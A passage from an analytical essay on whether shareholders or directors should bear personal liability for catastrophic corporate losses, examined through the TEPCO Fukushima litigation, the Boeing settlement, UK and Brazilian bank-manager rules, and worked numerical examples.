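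A chief executive with more shares would have to face a larger liability. Spamann (2015), in *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?*, puts the median American chief executive's effective stake at about 0.4%. For an executive with that stake in the same firm, the liability would have to exceed $20 million. Both figures leave out risk aversion and depend on the assumption that courts always detect neglect and never blame a careful board. Still, a payment could change the decision even if it compensated almost nobody.

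### Waivers, indemnities and insurance

A claim against directors for such losses would almost certainly fail today. The business judgment rule protects an informed, good-faith decision unless it was so bad that nobody could plausibly have justified it. William Allen, a former head of Delaware's specialist business court, defended the rule because directors would otherwise face a "stupefying disjunction between risk and reward". Without the rule, a director could owe the whole loss from a failed gamble despite getting only a small part of the gain if it had succeeded.

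Claims that the board failed to supervise the business are also hard to win in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Directors there must try in good faith to set up a monitoring system, and they are liable only if they utterly fail to set one up or consciously ignore it. Armour and Gordon report that the courts have applied this duty to breaches of the law, not to ordinary business risks.

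Directors would probably pay nothing even if they were proved grossly negligent. In 1985, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company without adequately informing themselves. The legislature responded the next year by adding section 102(b)(7) to the state's company law. The section lets a company use its charter (its founding document) to waive directors' liability for damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Spamann notes that large American companies routinely adopt this waiver. Delaware extended the section to senior officers in 2022, but only for shareholders' own claims, so officers can still owe damages in a derivative suit.

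Where no waiver applies, the company or an insurer may still pay on the director's behalf. A company's promise to cover costs that directors incur through their work is called an indemnity. In a derivative suit, Delaware generally allows the company to reimburse a director's legal costs but not damages, because the damages are owed to the company itself. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance can cover those damages, although policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud. Spamann points out that for a director, insurance or an indemnity has much the same effect as having no liability.

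A ban on insurance may also be hard to enforce. The FDIC forbids banks from buying insurance that covers their directors for certain regulatory fines, but Armour and Gordon report that directors can apparently avoid the ban by paying for that part of the insurance themselves. Armour and Gordon would therefore require directors to agree not to insure against the new liability.

American courts held bank directors liable for ordinary negligence, partly to protect depositors, until deposit insurance made this seem less necessary. Restoring that standard might require federal action, because a company that disliked one state's rule could reincorporate in another. The Federal Reserve could, for example, forbid the largest banks from waiving directors' liability in their charters. The Dodd-Frank Act already lets the FDIC recover up to two years' pay from negligent directors and executives of such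 a bank, but only after the bank has failed and the FDIC has taken it over.

### What judges can tell about a failed gamble

Critics fear that hindsight bias would lead judges to punish boards for bad luck, because a risk looks more obvious after it has led to disaster. Spamann reports that experiments on judges have given mixed results, and that there seems to be no evidence specific to company law. A stronger objection is that business decisions are hard to compare. An expert can tell a court how surgeons usually perform an operation, but few companies face the same strategic choices as Google.

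Hindsight bias makes a disaster look foreseeable whether the board was careless or careful, so it reduces the reward for being careful. Armour and Gordon's defense of it is therefore unconvincing. They suggest that the bias is useful in this setting because the industry's own idea of reasonable care is likely to be too lax.

Spamann's better answer is that an unreliable court can still improve directors' incentives. Suppose a company normally gives each director 0.1% of its shares. It could instead pay the director the shares' value in cash, add options that pay out if the share price rises, and make the director owe 0.1% of any fall in the company's value that a court blames on the board. If the court blamed the board for every fall, the director would be in the same position as with the shares. If the court sometimes recognised bad luck, a careful director would bear less risk.

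Making directors liable for large losses works only if the liability is partial, because full liability for a loss of billions would ruin even a careful director after one mistaken judgment. Spamann suggests, as an illustration, that a chief executive might owe 1% of the loss and each director 0.1%. On a $6 billion loss, the chief executive would owe $60 million and each director $6 million.

### Timid boards and empty seats

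Partial liability could still make directors too timid, because they would be protecting themselves with the firm's money. Suppose the outside director with $200,000 of shares would owe $3 million after a disaster, however careful the board had been. That director would benefit personally if the firm spent up to about $3 billion a year to remove a 1% chance of disaster. A board of such directors might waste enormous sums or refuse loans to sound businesses. One of Spamann's remedies would let courts penalise only excessive caution, but that would defeat the purpose of Armour and Gordon's rule. The rule therefore depends on courts excusing boards that have taken reasonable care.

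Good candidates might also refuse to serve, or demand much more pay. A cap based on earnings would largely address the concern about damages, because directors could lose no more in damages than they were paid. They would still risk their reputations and years of litigation. Armour and Gordon also expect that supervising risk would become a full-time job, which would rule out many people who now combine a board seat with other work.

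Spamann's main objection to director liability is its cost. Legal fees in a large case can exceed $10 million, and lost management time can cost more. If a week of the chief executive's attention adds 0.1% to the value of a $50 billion company, a week spent on a lawsuit costs $50 million. Spamann doubts that director liability is usually worth this cost at a listed company, where pay tied to the share price already gives managers fairly good incentives.

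That reasoning assumes that the share price reflects the harm a company does. Spamann accepts that liability may be useful when the price does not reflect that harm, citing Armour and Gordon's proposal as an example. He would first compare it with changes to bankers' pay, and warns that the best level of liability could be zero if courts cannot tell whether a bank took too much risk. Armour and Gordon had already judged pay reform insufficient. International guidelines called for banks to defer 40–60% of senior executives' variable pay for at least three years, but by 2014 lobbying and disputes between agencies had delayed the American rules. Some European banks were reportedly avoiding a cap on bonuses by paying "allowances" instead.

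### Would diversified shareholders enforce the duty?

A derivative suit does not need a large investor's support. Law firms usually bring these suits on behalf of a shareholder with a small stake, hoping to take their fees from the damages. Armour and Gordon expect these firms to be more determined than regulators, who are easier for the industry to influence. But the cap on damages weakens lawyers' incentive to sue, because they will not spend $10 million to recover a few years of directors' fees. Spamann suggests that the company might have to pay successful lawyers directly, on condition that the directors also pay something.

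Large investors' views matter more for whether companies would accept the duty. Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, argues that index funds, which own shares across the whole market, should use their votes to reduce risks that threaten the whole portfolio. For example, the funds might support a large bank's cautious managers against an activist investor who wanted more risk. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, doubt that such funds would achieve much against climate change, because any serious effort would sacrifice some companies' profits to benefit others. They also hold that directors are expected under company law to focus on their own firm. In a later chapter with the same title, Kahan and Rock (2024) add that fund managers serve many clients with different portfolios, so sacrificing one company for the rest could conflict with their duties to those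 clients.

In a reply also titled *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2023) points out that company law already lets boards favour one group of shareholders. In one case, a Delaware court allowed a parent company to take large dividends from a subsidiary, which left the subsidiary short of cash for its own opportunities. Gordon argues that if boards can favour a controlling shareholder, they can also favour a diversified majority. He asks whether Kahan and Rock would really deny shareholders any role in restraining a firm like Lehman Brothers. He concedes that practical obstacles make it hard for investors to act together.

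Gordon's reply is persuasive for a board that chooses to be cautious, but it does not require boards to be cautious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) describes a Delaware case, *McRitchie*, that drew this distinction. The court refused to compel directors to serve the interests of diversified investors, but outlined ways a company could adopt such a duty itself. Funds have little reason to campaign for this duty, because clients compare each fund with its rivals, which hold many of the same shares and would share the benefit without paying for the campaign. A legislature or regulator would therefore probably have to impose it. Once the duty existed, shareholders would have an ordinary reason to support a suit, since any damages would go to a company they owned.

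### A duty to the public

Directors could instead owe a duty directly to the people their firm's failure would harm. Schwarcz (2015), in *Keynote Reflections*, proposes such a "public governance duty" for managers of systemically important firms. Managers would breach it by taking a risk whose expected benefit to investors did not "considerably outweigh" its expected cost to the public. He calculates the public cost by multiplying together the chance that a project fails, the chance that its failure brings down the firm, and the harm the firm's collapse would cause.

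In Schwarcz's example, a project has an 80% chance of earning $50 million and a 20% chance of losing $20 million, so investors gain $36 million on average. If the project fails, there is a 10% chance that the firm fails too, which would cost the public $500 million. The expected public cost is therefore $10 million, and the managers may go ahead. If the firm's failure would cost the public $1.5 billion, the expected cost rises to $30 million and the managers might be liable. The project would still have a net gain of $6 million on average, but Schwarcz deliberately requires a margin of safety. He does not say how large it should be.

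The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of the firm's collapse, which Schwarcz would have policymakers set. He suggests using the cost of a government rescue, or the losses of businesses that deal directly with the firm. He rejects using the cost of a full financial crisis, because one firm's failure is unlikely to cause one by itself. But an unlikely crisis can still account for most of the expected harm. If the collapse had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion crisis, that would add $10 billion to the expected harm, 20 times the original estimate of $500 million.

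Schwarcz expects that shareholders won't sue over harm to the public, so he would let the government sue. Members of the public could also sue and keep part of the money, as Americans already can when they sue someone for defrauding the federal government. The usual objection to any such duty, which Schwarcz (2016) sets out in *Regulating Corporate Governance in the Public Interest*, is that profitable companies bring jobs and other benefits, and that lawmakers can deal with the harm by banning or regulating particular actions. Armour and Gordon's account of how managers weaken regulation is a partial answer.

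Schwarcz's duty would require managers to consider harm to people who own no shares, whom a diversified investor has no financial reason to protect. But managers could satisfy it more easily, because they would be liable only for gross negligence, which Schwarcz defines as failing to use even slight care. Following a reasonable procedure for weighing costs and benefits should protect them. A board that carelessly estimated the danger might therefore escape liability under Schwarcz's duty but not under Armour and Gordon's.

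## What has happened when directors were pursued for very large losses?

The clearest test of director liability for a very large loss followed the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, cutting power to four reactors and causing three meltdowns. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has been paying for the damage since, mostly with money advanced by the state. Some of its shareholders sued five former directors on the company's behalf. They won an order for ¥13.3 trillion in damages, but an appeal court overturned it.

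### Who has paid for Fukushima

Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for nuclear damage, with no cap. In September 2026, an Osaka court held TEPCO liable to evacuees regardless of negligence but rejected their claim against the government (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*).

No private company could easily have paid the resulting bill. TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation by March 2026 and had received ¥11.5 trillion from the state, according to Japan's Board of Audit, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). By then, TEPCO expected compensation to reach ¥13.8 trillion, up from a 2021 estimate of ¥12.3 trillion. The state gives bonds to a public corporation, which cashes them as TEPCO needs money. The corporation repays the treasury from levies on all nuclear operators,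 an extra levy on TEPCO and, eventually, the sale of its TEPCO shares.

The auditors calculated that the state would recover its money by the 2050 financial year if everything went to plan, but not until 2065 if the extra levy and the share price stayed at recent levels. The plan assumes that the corporation can sell its TEPCO shares at an average of ¥1,500, but they averaged only ¥615 in the year to March 2026. Taxpayers also bear the interest. The cost of dismantling the plant is still growing, and charges of more than ¥900 billion pushed TEPCO to a net loss of ¥454 billion that year, according to Jiji Press's *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026).

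Yoichiro Hamabe, a Japanese law professor who argues in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* for holding TEPCO's directors liable, thinks the company would probably have gone bankrupt without this support. TEPCO's case resembles the bank rescues that worried Armour and Gordon, because the company stayed open while the public financed its losses.

### An order nobody could pay

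*News Watch*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports that the shareholders first asked TEPCO's auditors to sue, then went to court themselves in March 2012 when the auditors did not. By the time of the appeal, they were claiming ¥23.4 trillion, all payable to TEPCO.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court held four of the five defendants liable: the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, the former president Masataka Shimizu, and the former vice-presidents Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. It was the first time a court had found former TEPCO managers liable to pay compensation, as Johnston (2022), in *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima*, reported. The award had three parts:

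| Loss to TEPCO | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to victims | ¥7.0834 trillion |
| Decontamination and storage of waste | ¥4.6226 trillion |
| Decommissioning and contaminated water | ¥1.6150 trillion |
| Total | ¥13.3210 trillion |

The court found that the fifth defendant had also neglected his duty, but only from about July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

The four were jointly liable, so TEPCO could have demanded the whole sum from any of them. If each had owned ¥1 billion, together they could have paid 0.03% of it. The 5% annual interest that the shareholders claimed would have added about ¥666 billion a year. Directors can therefore be judgment-proof too, and far less able to pay than the company they run.

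Katsumata's death in October 2024, while the appeal was under way, made collection even less likely. His widow and all but one of his children renounced their inheritance. The remaining child accepted it on terms that limited liability for his debts to the value of his estate. The High Court recorded these steps in its judgment, but there was no longer a debt to enforce.

### The warning

The case depended on an earthquake forecast that a government research body published in 2002. The body said that a magnitude 8 earthquake capable of causing a large tsunami could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. It estimated the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole stretch and 6% for any particular part.

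TEPCO's tsunami engineers decided in 2007 that a safety review ordered by the regulator would have to take the forecast into account. In March 2008 their consultants calculated that the sea could reach 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site. The company had planned for 5.7 metres. The main buildings of the four reactors stood on ground at 10 metres, and their backup electrical equipment was on the lower floors.

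In June 2008 the engineers spent at least an hour and a half explaining this to Muto and discussing sea walls and a breakwater. That summer Muto decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the forecast before TEPCO committed to any construction. TEPCO expected the study to take about three years. At a meeting of senior executives in February 2009, a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, and nobody asked what the figure was based on.

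The District Court regarded the forecast as credible and held that directors of a nuclear company owed a heightened duty of care because an accident could be so destructive. It concluded that the four directors should have promptly ordered protective measures, which would very probably have prevented the accident. Hamabe compares this heightened duty with earlier Japanese cases in which courts required particular care from bank directors.

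### Why the High Court reversed the order

On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cleared all the defendants. The judges accepted that the shareholders did not have to prove that a tsunami as large as the real one was foreseeable, because any wave above 10 metres might have cut the power. But they set a demanding test for how foreseeable such a wave had to be for the directors to be liable.

They reasoned that if such a wave was likely enough to oblige directors to act, it might arrive before the sea wall was finished. A nuclear accident would be so terrible that nobody could responsibly run the plant in the meantime. The directors' duty would therefore have been to shut it down, along with the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, which the same calculation showed would flood. Together the plants generated about 23% of the electricity that TEPCO's region used. Fuel for the replacement power stations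 cost roughly ¥7–11 per kilowatt-hour, compared with about ¥0.5 for nuclear fuel. So the evidence had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown even to people who cared most about the electricity supply.

The judges found the forecast insufficient. The body that published it had rated its reliability on where and how often earthquakes would occur as C on a scale from A to D. In a 2004 survey, six seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that it could happen only where one had happened before. The government's disaster council had left the Fukushima area out of its plans, and the nuclear regulator had not objected to TEPCO's approach. Muto's staff explained his decision to outside experts and other power companies, and none of them opposed it or suggested closing the plant. TEPCO's own engineers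 had pressed for using the forecast mainly because they expected the regulator's reviewers to insist on it, and none of them felt a disaster was imminent.

In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the defendants Takekuro and Muto on criminal charges of professional negligence causing death and injury. The shareholders took their civil case to the same court, which had not ruled when Hamabe wrote in July 2025. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, published in 2026, still gave the High Court's decision as the latest in the suit.

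### What the High Court's test does to incentives

The High Court was right to take the scientific disagreement seriously, since the directors had to decide before they knew which experts were correct. But under its reasoning, the worse the possible accident, the more drastic the action required of directors, and so the stronger the evidence needed before they have any duty to act. Directors of the most dangerous plants may therefore be the hardest to hold liable.

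The court's reasoning also made it hard to argue that a precaution cheaper than a shutdown would have been enough. The shareholders proposed an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025). They also argued that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years. The judges replied that nobody at the time would have relied on watertight doors alone against a wave several metres above the site, and that the plant would have had to close during the work anyway.

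Directors could instead have weighed each precaution against the loss it would prevent. TEPCO's consultants estimated in 2004 that a tsunami would reach 10 metres at one of the reactors slightly less than once in 100,000 years. A second analysis, delivered just after the accident and so too late to act on, put the frequency at slightly less than once in 10,000 years. With damages of ¥13.3 trillion, the expected loss was at most ¥133 million a year on the first estimate and ¥1.3 billion on the second. Either could justify some cheaper protection, but not closing two large power stations. These figures are rough because the method was experimental, but they show why directors could have a duty to take modest precautions before there is enough evidence to justify a shutdown.

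Japan Atomic Power, which owned the Tokai No. 2 plant further south, took such precautions. It started tsunami works in December 2008 and finished them by September 2009, building an embankment from soil left over from other construction and fitting flood doors and barriers. The High Court considered the waterproofing inadequate and did not accept that the company had foreseen a disaster. The court may be right on both points, but the company still reduced its risk without first settling the scientific argument.

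Hamabe objects that the ruling excuses inaction whenever a serious danger is not imminent. The judges themselves wrote that, now that the accident has happened, courts should require less specific foresight in future cases and consider placing a heavier responsibility on nuclear directors. It is unclear how much this will change. Kyodo's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors* reports a case in which shareholders of another utility invoked the directors' duty of care before any accident. The judge held that directors would not normally breach that duty by restarting reactors after experts had examined their safety.

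### Boeing and the duty to monitor

Shareholders in Delaware can sue directors for failing to supervise the business. This is called a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Delaware courts treat the failure as disloyalty, so the usual waiver of liability for carelessness does not protect the directors. But shareholders have to show bad faith, so TEPCO's executives would probably not have been liable under Delaware law, because they ordered a study after receiving a warning.

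For many years almost every such claim failed at an early stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in its business.

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board had not regularly discussed it, and that directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In September 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the main claim against the directors to go ahead. Two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million, without an admission of wrongdoing. Boeing also promised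 to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and an ombudsman for employees' concerns.

The directors' insurers paid the entire sum, which was about 1% of the roughly $20 billion that the crisis had cost Boeing. The directors still faced public criticism and a lawsuit, and insurers may have charged later boards more. But the case provides little evidence that directors will pay personally for a disaster, even when a claim survives Delaware's demanding standard.

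Recent developments have not resolved that doubt. In July 2025, on the second day of the trial, current and former directors and officers of Meta settled an $8 billion claim over Facebook's handling of users' data, so the judge never decided whether they were liable. Earlier that year Delaware narrowed the range of company records that shareholders can usually demand before suing, which matters because shareholders often rely on board minutes to show that directors never discussed a risk.

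### Bank managers in Britain and Brazil

Legislators can avoid some of the weaknesses of shareholder suits by letting public officials pursue managers. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, requires each bank to record which executive is responsible for each important part of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank may not pay the executive's fine or buy insurance against it.

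Individuals have personally paid only modest sums. After the bank TSB botched a move to a new computer system in 2018 and locked customers out of their accounts, regulators fined it £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620. Unlike the Boeing settlement, that fine came from an individual's own money.

A separate offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk, that their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected, and that the decision caused the failure. No one is known to have been convicted. Banks rarely fail because of a single decision, and a government rescue may prevent the failure that the offence requires.

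Brazil puts managers' wealth at risk much sooner. When the central bank takes over or liquidates a bank, a 1974 law automatically freezes the assets of everyone who managed it during the previous twelve months. Managers can be jointly liable for the bank's losses, although Brazilian lawyers disagree about whether the authorities must prove fault. Controlling shareholders are liable without fault, and a 1997 law extended the freeze to them. When the central bank liquidated Banco Master in November 2025, it announced that the assets of the bank's controllers and former managers were frozen.

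A freeze helps stop managers from hiding their money while investigators establish what happened. It also applies to people who did nothing wrong, who may lose access to their property for years. That could deter capable managers from joining a troubled bank when it needs them. Freezing managers' assets also does not increase them, so the losses from a large enough failure will still exceed what managers own.

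### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

The best evidence that personal liability makes managers more careful comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of New England bankers between 1867 and 1880. Bank managers usually held shares that carried double liability. The date of their marriage determined whether creditors could also reach their wives' property.

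Under the old rules, much of a wife's property passed to her husband, and his creditors could seize it. New England states changed this in the middle of the century, but only for new marriages. A banker who married before the change could therefore have considerably more to lose than one who married after it, even if they worked in the same state, had the same job and had similar household wealth.

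Banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more for each dollar of capital. They were more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing bad loans instead of admitting losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The differences were greatest where the wife was relatively wealthy, as we would expect if the protected property caused them. Bankers who married later also tended to be younger, which could explain some of the difference in risk, but age does not readily explain why the wife's wealth mattered.

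The study found no sign that protecting bankers' property increased investment, which weakens the objection that liability makes managers too timid. It also suggests that liability can affect behaviour even when the amount at stake is much smaller than the loss. But these bankers ran small banks, owned shares in them and could see other banks failing. A well-insured outside director of a large company has much less at stake and may have less influence over its risks.

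### Liability that begins near insolvency

British law also has a rule against wrongful trading. When a company goes into insolvent liquidation or administration, a court can order directors to contribute to its assets if they kept it trading after they knew, or should have realised, that it had no reasonable prospect of avoiding this outcome. Directors have a defence if they then took every step they should have taken to minimise creditors' losses. In June 2024 the High Court ordered two former directors of the retailer BHS, which had collapsed in 2016, to pay £6.5 million each for wrongful trading.

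Mainzeal, a New Zealand construction company, failed in 2013 owing unsecured creditors about NZ$110 million. Its directors had kept it trading while it was insolvent, relying on unenforceable assurances of support from related companies. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered them to pay NZ$39.8 million plus interest, based on new debts the company had taken on without reasonable grounds to believe it could pay them. The court held one director, Richard Yan, liable for the full amount and limited the liability of the other three, including former prime minister Jenny Shipley, to NZ$6.6 million each before interest.

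The award was much closer than the TEPCO award to what directors and their insurers could pay. It covered a defined part of the creditors' losses, and the court adjusted each director's share to reflect his or her responsibility. But the duty protects creditors only when a company is already in serious financial trouble, and does little about a danger that has not yet affected the accounts. TEPCO was solvent when its engineers presented their 15.7-metre estimate, so a rule of this kind would not have required its directors to act on it.

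## Which regime works better in which kind of disaster?

Whether owner or director liability works depends on how a disaster affects the firm's finances as well as how much harm it causes. For example, TEPCO's shareholders would have owed nothing extra under a rule that applied only once a firm became insolvent, because the state kept the company in business. The table compares owner liability, as Hansmann and Kraakman or Romano and colleagues would design it, with the director liability that Armour and Gordon propose.

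| | Extended owner liability | Director liability |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Directors and officers, and controlling shareholders who gained from the risk |
| Recipient | Unpaid victims, or the state after a rescue | The company |
| Trigger | Insolvency or, in some plans, a public rescue | A large loss to the company, even if it stays solvent |
| Fault standard | No fault by the shareholder needed | Negligence for directors; undisclosed or unreviewed risks for officers |
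| Cap | None, or up to twice the average share price | An amount based on earnings from the job |
| Enforcer | A court, a liquidator or a public agency | Shareholders through a derivative suit, or a liquidator |
| Compensation | Partial with a cap, potentially full without one | Almost none |
| Deterrence | Depends on whether owners can pay and can influence managers | Depends on whether courts recognise neglect and directors pay personally |

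The debt-free firm in the earlier example has assets of $20 billion. Suppose its owners could owe up to another $20 billion and a negligent director could owe $50 million.

### An accident the firm can pay for

If an accident causes $8 billion of damage, a firm with $20 billion in assets pays its victims in full. The owners owe nothing more, because there is no shortfall to cover. Extra owner liability isn't needed, since the owners already bear the whole loss through their shares.

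A director may bear very little of the loss. One who owns 0.001% of the shares, for example, loses $80,000. Director liability, the only one of the two regimes that applies in this case, can therefore add to the director's incentive to prevent harm. The victims gain nothing from the $50 million the director pays, because it goes to the firm and so benefits its shareholders.

The same rule might also help prevent much larger disasters because, as Armour and Gordon note, poor risk management causes many smaller losses for every collapse. Suppose lax safety gave the firm a 4% annual chance of an $8 billion accident as well as a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. Careless directors would risk a claim about five times as often as they would if they could be sued only after the firm failed. This works only if the smaller accidents and the catastrophe have the same cause, which isn't always true.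 For example, a nuclear operator can handle routine faults well and still build its sea wall too low.

### A disaster that bankrupts the firm

After a $100 billion disaster, the victims can collect the firm's $20 billion in assets. Owner liability adds up to $20 billion from shareholders, for a total of $40 billion. If a liquidator collected 52% of what the shareholders owed, as receivers of failed national banks did, the victims would receive $30.4 billion.

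A liquidator could also pursue the firm's claim against a negligent director, but a $50 million payment would cover only 0.05% of the damage. Even if ten directors each paid that much, they would cover only 0.5%. Owner liability clearly compensates victims better, although they would still bear most of the loss.

Without a cap, the shareholders would owe the full $80 billion shortfall, four times what their shares had been worth. If they avoided paying half of it, the victims would still receive $60 billion, more than they could receive under a cap even if the shareholders paid everything they owed.

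Debt makes a cap based on share value much less useful. If the firm owed secured lenders $19 billion, its shares would be worth about $1 billion, so the owners would owe only another $1 billion. Victims would collect $2 billion in all.

### A rescue by the state

Suppose instead that the government pays the missing $80 billion to keep the firm open. The victims receive everything they are owed, and taxpayers bear the loss. If shareholders are liable only when the firm becomes insolvent, they owe nothing.

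Armour and Gordon see a basic weakness in owner liability for banks. Shareholders become personally liable only if the bank goes bankrupt, and politicians have strong reasons to prevent that. Even a government that let one large bank fail would try hard to save the others. Shareholders who expect a rescue have little reason to fear the extra liability. A claim against directors doesn't have this problem, because it arises when the firm suffers a loss, whether or not it goes bankrupt.

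Romano and colleagues agree that governments will keep rescuing banks, whatever they promise beforehand. They add that shareholders usually keep something in a rescue, because politicians step in while the shares still have some value. The rescue of the insurer AIG was harsh enough for shareholders to challenge it in court, yet it saved them from losing everything. When the government helps a healthy bank buy a failing one, as it did with Bear Stearns, the failing bank's shareholders can hold out for a better price, because rejecting the deal would endanger the economy. Romano and colleagues would therefore make a rescue a trigger for liability.

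In the example, if a rescue left the owners with $5 billion, they could lose only $15 billion. Halving the 1% chance of disaster would then save them $75 million a year, so they would not want precautions that cost $150 million. If they also owed $20 billion after a rescue, they could lose $35 billion, and halving the chance would save them $175 million a year, more than the precautions cost. The state would also recover a quarter of its $80 billion.

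This answers Armour and Gordon's objection, which applies to an insolvency trigger and not to owner liability in general. But a government unwilling to let a bank fail may also hesitate to demand billions from pension funds during the same crisis. Congress abandoned double liability after shareholders had to pay during the Depression. Collecting after the crisis would be easier, but it would also give shareholders time to lobby for relief. Owners might also press the board to delay asking for help, since accepting it would cost them $20 billion.

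Both sides assume that the prospect of a rescue makes firms take more risk. Schwarcz, whom Romano and colleagues cite on this point, objects that most studies assume this without offering evidence. If he is right, a rescue trigger would still save taxpayers money but might change firms' behaviour less.

Governments are most likely to rescue banks and firms that provide something essential, such as electricity. Armour and Gordon argue that, for other firms, a government's threat to withdraw licences, like the one BP faced, can raise effective liability to the value of the firm's operations in that country. A separate rescue trigger matters much less where the government is likely to punish a firm rather than rescue it.

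### Harm for which the firm owes nothing

In the last case, the disaster again costs $100 billion, but the firm is not liable, perhaps because the losses are purely economic or nobody can prove what caused them. The firm keeps its $20 billion and does not need a rescue. The owners have no unpaid damages to cover, and the directors have caused the company no loss, so neither regime applies.

Tort law does not cover most of the harm from a bank's collapse, but the bank itself has suffered heavy losses by the time that harm spreads. Those losses can make its directors liable, and a failure or rescue can make its owners liable. By contrast, a software company might lose nothing itself when its faulty update stops thousands of businesses from trading.

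A company that isn't liable for the harm it causes might still lose customers, and its directors could then owe it money for the lost business. But that loss might be far smaller than the harm to everyone else. Schwarcz's proposed duty to the public would not cover that harm, because it concerns harm from the firm's own failure. Lawmakers would first have to make the company liable for the harm, or regulate the activity directly.

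### What care is worth to the owners

Compensation matters, but a better regime would also prevent some disasters. The example firm's precautions cost $150 million a year. Under strict liability, they save its owners $100 million a year when $20 billion is at stake and $200 million a year when $40 billion is at stake, so the extra liability makes the precautions worthwhile.

This depends on how much the owners expect to pay. If they expect to pay only half of the extra $20 billion, the precautions save them $150 million and they break even. If they expect to pay 52%, the share that receivers collected from national bank shareholders, the precautions save them $152 million. Owners who expected to pay even slightly less than half would again prefer to do without the precautions.

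If shareholders are liable for an extra amount up to the value of their shares, the owners of a debt-free firm can lose twice as much. This halves the assets the firm needs for the precautions to be worthwhile, from $30 billion to $15 billion under strict liability and from $15 billion to $7.5 billion under negligence. Smaller firms would still skip the precautions, even if every shareholder paid in full.

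The cap is also weak for a firm with heavy debts. If the firm owes $19 billion, its owners' total exposure rises only from $1 billion to $2 billion, and the precautions save them $10 million a year. An uncapped rule would avoid this problem if the owners could pay.

### What care is worth to a director

Suppose a director receives 0.1% of the firm's profit. Skipping the precautions raises profit by $150 million, so the director gains $150,000 a year. The careless director also faces a 1% annual chance of a disaster and a $50 million liability, which is an expected cost of $500,000 if courts always recognise the neglect. If courts impose the liability in a fraction q of cases, the director does better to take care when:

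$500,000 × q > $150,000

Courts therefore have to hold a careless director liable in more than 30% of cases, assuming they never hold a careful one liable. If they were equally likely to hold either liable, care would reduce the director's expected liability only by making a disaster less likely, and the required rate would rise to 60%.

A director who also owned 0.1% of the shares would have another reason to take care. The shares would be worth $20 million, so halving the risk would save the director $100,000 a year. Director liability would then have to make up only the other $50,000, and a 10% chance of being held liable would be enough.

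Whether liability deters a director also depends on the size of the payment. Even if the court always detected neglect, it would have to impose more than $15 million to deter the director without shares. A cap of three years' pay would reach that sum only if the director earned at least $5 million a year. Making the director return the extra pay from skipping precautions would deter even less. Ten years of that pay would come to $1.5 million, and a 1% annual chance of losing it is an expected loss of $15,000 a year, a tenth of what the director gains.

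Director liability can begin with a smaller loss, and these figures show why that matters. If neglect exposed the director to a claim in 5% of years instead of 1%, a liability of just over $3 million would be enough to deter it. But insurance could undo the effect. If an insurer paid 90% of a $50 million award, a 1% annual risk would cost the director only $50,000 a year on average, and the director would gain by skipping the precautions even if courts always imposed liability.

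The chance of being held liable may also be lower than 30%. Armour and Gordon report that by 2014 British regulators had brought proceedings against only one senior executive over mismanagement at the country's large banks before the crisis. They fined Peter Cummings, who had headed corporate banking at HBOS, about $750,000. He had earned about $3.7 million in a single year. The regulator cited legal obstacles to pursuing others. Armour and Gordon expect private lawyers to be less reluctant to sue, but TEPCO's shareholders lost on appeal after 13 years of litigation.

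Director liability can change the same decision with far less money. In the example, $50 million of director liability may have the same effect as $20 billion of owner liability. But it works only if a court can recognise neglect. Owner liability does not require anyone to judge how well the shareholders supervised the firm, and if the firm is strictly liable, nobody has to decide which precautions were reasonable either. Owner liability is therefore more promising where experts disagree about safety, while director liability is more useful where a board has ignored a clear standard.

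### Would owners pass the pressure on to managers?

The owners' calculation assumes that the firm does what they want. Once they stand to lose $40 billion, the precautions earn them a net $50 million a year. An investor with 5% of the shares gains $2.5 million of that, enough to justify hiring experts to question the board, but one with 0.01% gains $5,000 and will probably do nothing.

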